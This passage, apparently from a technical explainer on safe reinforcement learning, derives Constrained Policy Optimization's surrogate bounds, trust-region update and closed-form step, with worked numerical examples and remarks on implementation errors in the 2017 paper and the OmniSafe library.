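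The reply is convincing on reuse, because people can inspect, test and reapply a separate cost function without first separating it from the reward. The limit may still need to change with the task, since a total cost that is acceptable over a hundred steps may be too strict or too lax over a thousand. The claim about easier learning is weaker, as Ray and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and report no experiment on it.

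Most of the objection still holds after this reply. A limit specifies how much cost is acceptable, and a learned multiplier saves the designer from guessing a weight, but neither helps if the cost function measures the wrong thing. If a robot's cost function counts only contacts at its front bumper, for example, the robot can meet any limit while reversing into people, and training will favour this whenever the robot works faster in reverse. Learning the cost function from human data may reduce such errors, but the same data could improve a penalty just as well.

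## How is the constrained policy update derived, and what does it guarantee?

Given a sound cost function and a limit, CPO has to estimate a new policy's cost before the agent acts on it, using only data from the old policy, to stay within the limit at every update. It cannot run each candidate to measure its cost, because the limit is meant to prevent unsafe policies from being run.

In principle, an algorithm can use old runs in place of new ones if it weights each run by how much more likely the new policy makes it. The weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each step. If every ratio in a 500-step run is 1.05, the product is about 40 billion, so a few unusual runs can dominate the average. CPO avoids these products by working with advantages, which compare the two policies one action at a time.

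### The performance difference identity

Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. This is the quantity $x(s,a)$ from the linear program, added up over actions. For any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A^\pi(s,a)\bigr].$$

The new policy's gain is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average advantage of its actions, measured with the old policy's values, in the states that the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved this as a lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. In a run of the new policy, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is, on average, $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. When these terms are multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and summed over all steps, the value of every later state appears twice with opposite signs and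 cancels, leaving the return of the run minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. Averaging over runs gives $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the shares of time add up to 1, while the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The identity holds for costs as well as rewards. In Belouadah and colleagues' formulation, the goal of each round of policy search is therefore to find the policy with the highest average reward advantage among those whose average cost advantage fits within the limit.

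To use the identity, the algorithm must average over the new policy's actions and the states that policy would visit. It can account for the change in actions by weighting each advantage by the ratio $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, because it can compute both policies' probabilities for every recorded action. Accounting for the change in states is harder, because how often the new policy would visit each state depends on the environment's unknown dynamics.

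### The surrogates

The remedy is to use the old policy's states instead. This gives an estimate, called a surrogate, for each of the two returns:

$$L_R(\pi')=J_R(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_R^\pi(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^\pi(s,a)\bigr]$$

For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions, and turning right at both leads it into a hazard with a cost of 1. If it turns right with probability $p$ at each junction, its true expected cost is $p^2$, ignoring discounting. Now suppose the data come from a policy with $p=0.5$. Under that policy, the expected cost is 0.25 at the first junction and 0.5 at the second, which the agent reaches only after a right turn, in half of its runs. The surrogate is then

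$$L_C=0.25+0.25\,(2p-1)+0.5\times0.5\,(2p-1)=p-0.25.$$

At $p=0.5$, the surrogate and the true cost both equal 0.25 and rise at a rate of 1, but they differ at other values of $p$. With a limit of 0.49, the surrogate constraint allows any $p$ up to 0.74, where the true cost is 0.548. The error arises because the new policy reaches the second junction in 74% of runs, while the surrogate uses the old policy's 50%. The new policy's expected cost advantage there is 0.24, so the surrogate underestimates the true cost by $0.24\times0.24\approx0.058$. Both factors shrink as the new policy approaches the old one, so halving the change in $p$ cuts the error to a quarter.

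The agreement in value and slope holds in general. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true return, but this does not determine how large the step can be.

Kakade and Langford had answered that question for one kind of step. Their new policy usually follows the old one, but in every state it follows an improved policy with a small probability $\alpha$. The gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and for small $\alpha$ the possible error grows with $\alpha^2$, so some positive $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement. They recommend $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$, where $\mathbb{A}$ is the improved policy's advantage over the old policy, averaged over the states the old policy visits, on a scale where the highest possible return is $R$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is a tenth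 of $R$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the agent follows the improved policy in an average of one in 8,000 decisions, for a guaranteed gain of 0.125% of the highest possible return.

### How wrong can a surrogate be?

Schulman and colleagues extended this analysis to arbitrary new policies, but they measured the change in policy by the largest divergence in any state, and an agent cannot check every state. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that uses the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits, which the agent can estimate from its data. They credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound at the same time.

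The proof starts from the error itself. Subtracting the surrogate from the exact identity leaves

$$J_C(\pi')-L_C(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\bigl[d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\bigr]\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^\pi(s,a)\bigr].$$

Let $\epsilon_C$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]$. The error is then at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total shift in the state distribution, $\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)|$.

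The next step is to limit that shift. The total variation divergence, $D_{TV}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities in a state. If an agent changes from going fast 50% of the time to 60%, it is 0.1. A different action can take the agent to a different state and keep it on a different course for the rest of the run, which lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps in discounted terms. Achiam and colleagues show that

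$$\sum_s\bigl|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\bigr|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\bigr].$$

It remains to convert total variation into KL divergence, the measure that defines the trust region. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. The conversion can be nearly exact or quite wasteful. For the change from 50% to 60%, it gives 0.100, practically the true value. For a change from 1% to 21%, it gives 0.48 when the total variation is only 0.2. Since the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the inequality also holds for the average divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ over the old policy's states. Putting the pieces together,

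$$J_C(\pi')\le L_C(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The same argument gives a lower bound for reward, with the error term subtracted and $\epsilon_R$ in place of $\epsilon_C$.

### An update that never breaks the limit

These bounds justify an update with a strict guarantee. Write $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ for the coefficients of the square root in the reward and cost bounds. The new policy solves

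$$\max_{\pi}\;L_R(\pi)-\alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\le d.$$

If the old policy is feasible, this problem always has a solution, because keeping the old policy gives zero divergence and satisfies the cost limit. Any other solution has a reward bound at least as high as the old policy's return and a cost bound within the limit. The true reward therefore never falls, and the true cost never exceeds $d$.

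The large coefficients are a problem. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, so $(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.000025 and $\beta_k$ is about 56,000 times $\epsilon_C$. Suppose $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1 and the old policy's cost is 1 below the limit. Even if the step leaves the surrogate cost unchanged, the penalty uses up the margin once the average divergence reaches $3\times10^{-8}$. An agent that goes fast half the time would reach this divergence by going fast 50.013% of the time instead. A policy already at the limit has no margin, so it can change only if the surrogate cost falls by more than the penalty rises.

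The reward penalty is just as restrictive. For small policy changes, the square root of the divergence and the gain in the surrogate both grow in proportion to the size of the change. If the penalty coefficient is large and fixed in advance, the penalty can outweigh the gain for every step size, in which case the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged.

### From penalties to a trust region

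Schulman and colleagues had run into the same problem in learning without cost limits. In their theory, the penalty was on the largest KL divergence in any state, with a coefficient of $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action. At $\gamma=0.995$ that is about 159,000 times $\epsilon$, and they note that the resulting steps would be very small. They replaced the penalty with a limit, maximising the surrogate while keeping the divergence below a chosen number $\delta$. Since a separate limit for each state would be impractical, they limited the average divergence, which worked about as well in their experiments as limiting the largest. The resulting algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), is the method that Achiam and colleagues trained with fixed penalties in the Ant-Circle test.

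CPO makes the same replacement and adds the cost surrogate:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;L_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

With several costs, each has its own surrogate condition. A typical $\delta$ is 0.01. This lets the agent that goes fast half the time move to about 57% in one update, a change more than 500 times larger than under the penalised update.

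The larger steps come at the price of a weaker guarantee. In the penalised update, the possible error counts towards the limit, so the algorithm has to leave room for it. In CPO, only the surrogate cost has to stay within $d$, and the possible error comes on top. "No violation" becomes "a violation of bounded size", as Achiam and colleagues state in their second proposition:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

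Their first proposition limits the possible loss of reward in a single update:

$$J_R(\pi_{k+1})\ge J_R(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The reward guarantee holds because the old policy is a candidate, so the chosen policy's reward surrogate is at least as high as the old return. Achiam and colleagues prove this for TRPO and extend it to CPO. But the argument requires the old policy to be feasible. If its cost is over the limit, CPO may have to accept a lower surrogate reward to bring the cost down.

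The cost bound measures the excess from the limit $d$, not from the old policy's cost, so the permitted violations do not add up over training as long as each update has a solution.

### The guarantee in numbers

At $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, the settings in the original experiments, the permitted excess is about 5,629 times $\epsilon_C$. The cost limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require the expected cost advantage to be below 0.00018 in every state.

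The bound is so loose because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limit the probability of a high cost. It notes that its bounds and CPO's both loosen as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks to compensate. The table shows how quickly the bound loosens.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Rough horizon in steps | Permitted excess at $\delta=0.01$ | $\delta$ needed for an excess of at most 1, if $\epsilon_C=0.1$ |
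|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | $13\,\epsilon_C$ | $6\times10^{-3}$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.995 | 200 | $5{,}629\,\epsilon_C$ | $3\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | $141{,}000\,\epsilon_C$ | $5\times10^{-11}$ |

The guarantee is meaningful for a task that takes ten steps but not for the walking robots. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 200 at $\gamma=0.995$, and the bound exceeds that maximum once $\epsilon_C$ passes 0.036. This is a small value for an advantage, which is a difference in total future cost, when totals can reach 200.

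The algorithm can behave well even if its worst-case bound is loose, and whether trained agents stay within their limits has to be tested by experiment. But the bound is pessimistic for a real reason, which an invented example shows. The example uses the same $\gamma$ and $\delta$, with a cost limit of 10. At the start of each run, a robot enters one of two areas and stays there. One area is harmless. In the other, working fast costs 1 per step and working slowly costs nothing. The old policy enters the risky area in one run in 1,000 and works fast there 10% of the time, so its expected cost is about 0.02. The new policy enters the risky area in 30% of runs and always works fast there.

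CPO's conditions allow this step. The average divergence is only 0.0096, because the choice of area takes up one step of a run and the old policy is almost never in the risky area. The surrogate cost is 6.1, comfortably within the limit, but the true cost is 59.7. The surrogate accounts for the robot entering the risky area more often, but it uses the old policy's cost per entry, about 20, when the new policy's is about 200. The trust region limits only the average divergence, which can stay small even if behaviour changes completely in states that the old policy rarely visited.

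*CUP* (2022), which presents a later algorithm for the same problem, describes its bound as tighter than CPO's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which would reduce 5,629 to 28. An improvement of that size cannot hold for every problem if the advantage and the total variation are measured in the same way. Suppose the old policy never enters the risky area and would always work slowly there. A new policy that enters it in 10% of runs and always works fast has a surrogate cost of 0 and a true cost of 19.9. The 2017 bound, in its total variation form, allows 39.8, which is only twice the true cost, so a bound 200 times tighter would be false here.

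*ProSh* (2025) argues that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This is correct for CPO. A designer who needs a guaranteed excess below 1 on a long task would have to shrink the trust region until learning nearly stops, which the trust region was supposed to prevent. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the method works at all, because it identifies what makes the surrogate wrong and shows that smaller steps reduce the error.

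### What the guarantee leaves out

The two propositions assume that every advantage and expected cost is known exactly. Tangri and Calliess point out that neither CPO's bounds nor their own include the error from estimating these quantities from runs. That error can be large. On the simulated humanoid task, Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps per update in runs of up to 1,000 steps, or 50 full-length runs. If the cost return had a standard deviation of 10 across runs, the estimate of $J_C$ alone would have a standard error of 1.4, against a limit of 10. An update aimed exactly at the limit would then exceed it about half the time, even with a perfect surrogate.

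Errors in the cost advantages also matter, in either direction. Achiam and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, a standard technique that reduces noise by giving less weight to an action's distant consequences. On the more complex robots, they found that cost advantages without this extra discounting greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, and they had to search for a suitable setting. The later version of the CUP paper, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), extends the surrogate bounds to this estimator, so the theory covers the quantity that practical algorithms compute.

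*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses learned cost values that are too low, which are especially harmful because the surrogate then accepts policies that it should reject. Its remedy stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost based on them to the surrogate. It also relies on a trust region, because the stored states are relevant only while the new policy visits similar states.

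The guarantee also assumes that the update has a solution. If the old policy's cost is far over the limit, perhaps because training started from an unsafe policy or an earlier update went wrong, there may be no policy in the trust region with a surrogate cost within $d$. CPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, and the propositions do not apply. They do not limit how many recovery steps the agent needs or how much cost it incurs before the policy meets the limit. The neural-network version of CPO adds further approximations because it solves a simplified form of the update.

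A more basic mismatch is that the theorem covers an infinite discounted sum of costs, while most benchmarks limit the undiscounted total over a run of fixed length. Discounting shrinks late costs. With $\gamma=0.995$ and a cost of 1 per collision, 25 collisions in a run of 1,000 steps count as 23.6 if they happen in the first 25 steps, but only 0.18 if they happen in the last 25.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, tested how much this matters when predicting the effect of an update. In a simple task where the cost depends only on the agent's position along a line, they used a surrogate like CPO's to predict the change in the plain total cost. The prediction error was larger than the change itself (a relative error above 1). They argue that this misdirects updates throughout the field, since deep reinforcement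 learning methods with cost limits generally treat such costs as if runs were infinite. Their estimator avoids the problem by differentiating through the simulated physics, so it requires a differentiable simulator or learned model.

### Guarantees in finite-state problems

When a problem has finitely many states and actions, theorists can prove guarantees that include the errors of learning from limited data. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider runs of $H$ steps in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has to learn the transition probabilities by acting. They ask how many runs it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within $\eta$ of the best feasible policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answers are

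$$\frac{SAH^3}{\eta^2}\ \text{ if the cost may exceed the limit by }\eta,\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\eta^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed the limit at all.}$$

When small violations of the cost limit are allowed, the number of samples needed to learn a policy matches the known minimum for problems without a limit.

Zero violation is harder, and how much harder depends on $\zeta$, the Slater constant. This is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy:

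$$\zeta=d-\min_\pi J_C(\pi).$$

Slater's condition, which the zero duality gap theorem also required, is that $\zeta$ is positive. To avoid any violation despite imperfect estimates, the algorithm uses a stricter limit, $d-\Delta$. One way to meet it is to follow the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of runs and the best policy in the rest. If the best policy is at the original limit, this lowers the expected cost by at least $\Delta$. It also lowers the reward by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$, since no run can earn more than $H$. This loss is at most $\eta/2$ if $\Delta$ is at most $\zeta\eta/(2H)$, so the algorithm has to estimate costs to within about $\zeta\eta/H$ instead of $\eta$. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so it rises by a factor of about $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is the factor by which the two formulas differ.

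In the fast-or-slow problem, always going slow has a constraint cost of zero, so $\zeta$ equals the limit of 0.3. With a single decision per run, achieving zero violation takes about 11 times as many runs as allowing a small violation. In a problem with 100 steps where the safest policy's cost is only 1 below the limit, the factor is 10,000. If the safest policy's cost is exactly at the limit, the method does not work because there is no room for a margin.

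These results fall short of CPO's aim because they concern only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, a random mixture of all the policies it tried. Individual policies can exceed the limit during learning, and the analysis allows runs below the limit to offset runs above it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) observes that guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from.

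*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent that knows a policy strictly below the limit can learn with zero violation throughout, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The total reward lost grows with the square root of the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the agent can still keep the total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts.

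*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of violation. It limits the expected cost of each step, so a step below the limit cannot offset one above it. The agent does not know a safe policy in advance and may violate the limit while exploring. The total excess over the limit grows at most with the square root of the number of runs. With 100 times as many runs, the upper bound on the total is therefore about 10 times as large, and the bound on the average excess per run is about a tenth of what it was.

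None of these three algorithms would be practical for the ant, with its state of 32 numbers. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove for continuous states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Their agent has a cautious fallback policy and a learned model of the environment with uncertainty estimates. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the planned action and then switches to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over. They also tested the method on a physical robot system.

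The proof requires more prior knowledge than CPO does. The designer must know how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between neighbouring states, and the model's uncertainty range must include the true environment. The fallback policy may be the hardest part to supply, because it must stay within the limit in every environment that the agent's initial model treats as plausible.

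## How is the update computed for a neural network?

For a neural network, the two surrogates and the KL divergence in CPO's update are complicated functions of thousands of weights, so finding the best policy exactly at every update would take too long. Achiam and colleagues instead replace the three functions with simple approximations near the old weights, solve the simplified problem with a formula, and check the result against the original surrogates.

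### The simplified problem

Let $x=\theta-\theta_k$ be the change in the weights. The approximation needs four quantities, all computed at the old weights:

- $g$, the gradient of the surrogate reward $L_R$;
- $b$, the gradient of the surrogate cost $L_C$;
- $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, the excess cost of the old policy, which is negative if the policy is within the limit;
- $H$, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the average KL divergence.

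For small steps, a straight line approximates each surrogate well. The divergence needs a quadratic term, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the old policy. The simplified problem is

$$\max_x\; g^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^Tx\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^THx\le\delta.$$

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the old weights, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights changes the policy a lot. Multiplying $g$ by a positive constant doesn't change the best step, but $b$ and $c$ must be in the same units.

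Later methods often keep this problem and change only its inputs. For example, in one version of the method from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, $b$ also includes the gradient of the extra cost for states near remembered dangers.

The quadratic term is accurate for small changes in policy but can be poor for larger ones. In the fast-or-slow problem, with $p$ as the only weight, $H=1/(p(1-p))$. For a move from 50% to 60%, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.020, which is correct to three decimals. For a move from 21% to 1%, it gives 0.12 when the true value is 0.19, so a step that seems to fit the trust region may be too long. For a move from 1% to 21%, it gives 2.0 instead of 0.46, which makes the step needlessly short. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that no theory describes how far the simplified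 problem's solution can be from the original's.

### Solving for the step

The Lagrangian of the simplified problem has two multipliers, $\nu$ for the cost limit and $\lambda$ for the trust region:

$$g^Tx-\nu\,(c+b^Tx)-\lambda\left(\tfrac12x^THx-\delta\right).$$

At the best $x$ its gradient is zero, so $g-\nu b=\lambda Hx$, and the step is

$$x=\frac1\lambda\,H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

The bracket is the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient, as in a penalised objective. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shortens the step in directions to which the policy is sensitive, and $1/\lambda$ sets the overall length. Putting this $x$ back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem:

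$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\nu\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}(g-\nu b)^TH^{-1}(g-\nu b)-\nu c+\lambda\delta.$$

With $m$ cost limits there are $m+1$ unknowns, however many weights the network has. With a single limit, a formula gives the answer. It uses three numbers:

$$q=g^TH^{-1}g,\qquad r=g^TH^{-1}b,\qquad s=b^TH^{-1}b.$$

If the cost limit did not exist, the best step would be $\sqrt{2\delta/q}\;H^{-1}g$, which is the TRPO step. It changes the predicted cost by $r\sqrt{2\delta/q}$. If the cost stays within the limit, CPO takes this step and $\nu$ is zero. Otherwise the best step lies where the plane meets the surface of the ellipsoid. Setting $b^Tx=-c$ and $x^THx=2\delta$ gives

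$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}.$$

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that takes a step of the same form, along $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$ to the edge of the trust region. The Lagrangian method uses its running multiplier as $\nu$, which they adjusted with a learning rate of 0.01 after finding that 0.001 did worse. CPO instead computes the $\nu$ that meets the limit in the current update.

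The fast-or-slow problem, where the surrogates are exact, shows the difference. If CPO starts at $p=10\%$ with $\delta=0.01$, the trust region lets it move to 14%, 19% and 25%. The fourth update reaches the limit of 30%, and the policy stays there. At that point the formula gives $\nu=r/s=6$, the multiplier around which the plain Lagrangian method kept cycling. Staying exactly at the limit assumes perfect estimates of $g$, $b$ and $c$; with noisy ones the policy would hover around it.

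### A factor of two

The 2017 CPO paper limits the step inconsistently, and anyone who implements the method from it has to resolve this. The main text limits $\tfrac12x^THx$ to $\delta$, as above, but the closed-form solution in the appendix limits $x^THx$ to $\delta$. The dual in the main text matches the appendix's limit, while the formula for recovery steps matches the main text's. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) repeats the equations unchanged.

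The fix is to write $2\delta$ wherever the appendix has $\delta$, as the formulas here and the code of the open-source library OmniSafe (2023) do. Copying the appendix literally makes the trust region smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in every direction. The algorithm then takes smaller steps, which is cautious, but it also treats some limits as infeasible when it could have met them.

### An example with two weights

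Suppose the network has two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $\delta=0.02$. Increasing either weight raises the reward equally, but only increasing the first raises the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta}=0.2$, and $q=2$, $r=1$ and $s=1$.

Let the old policy be 0.05 below the limit, so $c=-0.05$. Without a limit, the best step is $(0.141, 0.141)$. It would raise the cost by 0.141, almost three times the available room. The formula gives

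$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2-1}{0.04-0.0025}}\approx5.16,\qquad \nu=1-5.16\times0.05\approx0.74,$$

and the step is $(1-0.74,\;1)/5.16\approx(0.05,\;0.194)$. CPO uses up the room in the first weight and puts the rest of its movement into the second. The predicted reward rises by 0.244, compared with 0.283 without the limit. Merely shortening the unconstrained step until it fits would give $(0.05, 0.05)$ and a gain of only 0.1.

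The same gradients lead to different steps for other values of $c$:

| Excess cost $c$ | Situation | $\nu$ | Step | Change in reward | Excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Every step in the trust region meets the limit | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | −0.159 |
| −0.15 | Some steps break the limit, but the best one does not | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | −0.009 |
| −0.05 | The limit binds | 0.74 | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.244 | 0 |
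| 0.1 | Over the limit, but able to return in one step | 1.58 | (−0.1, 0.173) | +0.073 | 0 |
| 0.3 | No step in the trust region meets the limit | – | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 |

At $c=0.1$ the old policy is infeasible, but the update brings the cost back to the limit and still improves the reward. The multiplier is higher than before because loosening the limit slightly would now raise the best achievable reward by more.

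### When no step is enough

The largest cost reduction available inside the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, which is 0.2 in the example. If the policy exceeds its cost limit by more than this, the simplified problem has no solution. Sun, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that trust-region methods such as CPO depend on the trust region containing some feasible policies.

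The recovery step that CPO then takes lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

With $c=0.3$ this gives $(-0.2, 0)$ and leaves an excess of 0.1. If the gradients stay the same, the next update can bring the policy back to the limit with an ordinary step. Removing an initial excess of 1 would take five updates, and the agent would collect data with an infeasible policy before each one.

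Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction by continuity. As $c$ approaches 0.2 in the example, the part of the circle that meets the limit shrinks to the single point $(-0.2, 0)$, so the ordinary step turns smoothly into the recovery step. However, a recovery step can undo much of what the agent has learned about its task, because the formula doesn't include the reward gradient. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related algorithm, ACPO, that adds this gradient to its recovery direction. This can preserve more of what the agent has learned, but it slows the return to the limit when the reward and constraint gradients conflict.

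### Avoiding the matrix inverse

All these formulas contain $H^{-1}$. The network for the four-legged robot had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 4,500 weights, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. For the Atari networks of Schulman and colleagues, which had 33,500 weights, $H$ would have over a billion entries.

CPO needs only two products with the inverse, $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. The first is the solution of the linear system $Hx=g$, which the conjugate gradient method can solve without storing $H$. The method starts from $x=0$ and moves along $g$ to the point that best fits the equations. It then uses the remaining error, $g-Hx$, to choose a new direction that preserves the progress already made. Each round requires one product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. With $n$ weights, $n$ rounds would give the exact answer apart from rounding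 errors, but in practice programs stop much earlier.

Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 rounds and found that more rounds did not speed up learning. They also estimated $H$ from only 10% of the data, so the ten products together took about as much computation as one gradient. The smaller sample hardly worsened the step because $H$ only measures distance between policies.

Stopping conjugate gradients early may do more harm when there is a cost limit than when there is none. A moderate error in $H^{-1}g$, which is used to increase reward, slows learning slightly, but an error in $H^{-1}b$, which is used to reduce cost, can make the new policy exceed the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compared 10 and 20 conjugate gradient iterations on an ill-conditioned matrix, which stretches some directions far more than others and so makes the method converge slowly.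 With 20 iterations, the direction for reducing cost was more accurate and the policies kept to the limit better. The paper's experiments nevertheless used 10 iterations to save computation.

### Checking the step

The proposed step meets the limits of the simplified problem, but it may break those of the original because the surrogates are curved. CPO therefore finishes with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step, recomputes the surrogates and the divergence with the new weights, and shortens the step if any of these values fails its test. Schulman and colleagues report that, without a line search, TRPO occasionally takes large steps that ruin performance.

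The tests in OmniSafe are typical. The program tries up to 20 lengths, each 80% of the previous one, and accepts the first that passes:

1. The average divergence is at most $\delta$.
2. The surrogate cost rises by no more than the remaining room or, if the old policy is over the limit, does not rise at all.
3. If the old policy is within the limit, the surrogate reward does not fall.

If all 20 step lengths fail, the policy stays as it is and the agent collects new data. For a policy over the limit, the second test is weaker than the condition in Achiam and colleagues' pseudocode, which requires the surrogate cost to be within the limit. No step could pass that stricter test during recovery, so it must be weakened somewhat.

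*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) attributes CPO's errors to sampling, to the linear and quadratic approximations, and to conjugate gradients. The line search protects against errors from the approximations, because it recomputes the surrogates and the divergence without approximating them. It also catches conjugate gradient errors that make the divergence or the surrogate cost too high. It does little about sampling error, because it tests the new policy on the same batch of runs used to compute the step. If that batch contains few collisions, both the step and the test will be too lenient. The line search also doesn't account for the different states the new policy will visit, because the surrogates don't.

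*SB-TRPO* (2025) tested the same kinds of linear and quadratic approximation in its own trust-region method. It compared the predicted changes in reward, cost and divergence with the actual changes and found the predictions conservative. This is some evidence that the approximations are adequate, but the test used a different update and did not measure how well the batch represents the environment.

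### The complete loop

One round of CPO with a single cost limit looks like this:

```
repeat:
    run the current policy; record states, actions, rewards, costs
    estimate the reward and cost advantages
    estimate g, b and c = J_C - d
    solve H u = g and H w = b by conjugate gradients
    q = g·u,  r = g·w,  s = b·w

    if c > sqrt(2 δ s):                    # limit out of reach
        step = -sqrt(2 δ / s) w
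    else if c + r sqrt(2 δ / q) <= 0:      # TRPO step meets the limit
        step = sqrt(2 δ / q) u
    else:                                  # limit binds
        λ = sqrt((q - r²/s) / (2 δ - c²/s))
        ν = (r + λ c) / s
        step = (u - ν w) / λ

    shorten the step until it passes the line search
    add the step to the weights
```

A program also has to handle a few special cases. For example, $b$ and $s$ are zero when a batch has no costs, and OmniSafe then takes the TRPO step if the policy is within the limit.

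Mistakes in this loop are easy to make, and the line search hides some of them. OmniSafe's code defines $g$ as the direction that raises reward, but computes $\nu$ from $\lambda c-r$ instead of $\lambda c+r$. The minus sign is correct in Achiam and colleagues' appendix, where $g$ is the gradient of a quantity to minimise. On the two-weight example with $c=-0.05$, the code gives $\nu=0$ and a step of $(0.141, 0.141)$. The line search shortens this step five times, to $(0.046, 0.046)$. The policy stays within the limit, but the reward rises by 0.09 instead of 0.24.

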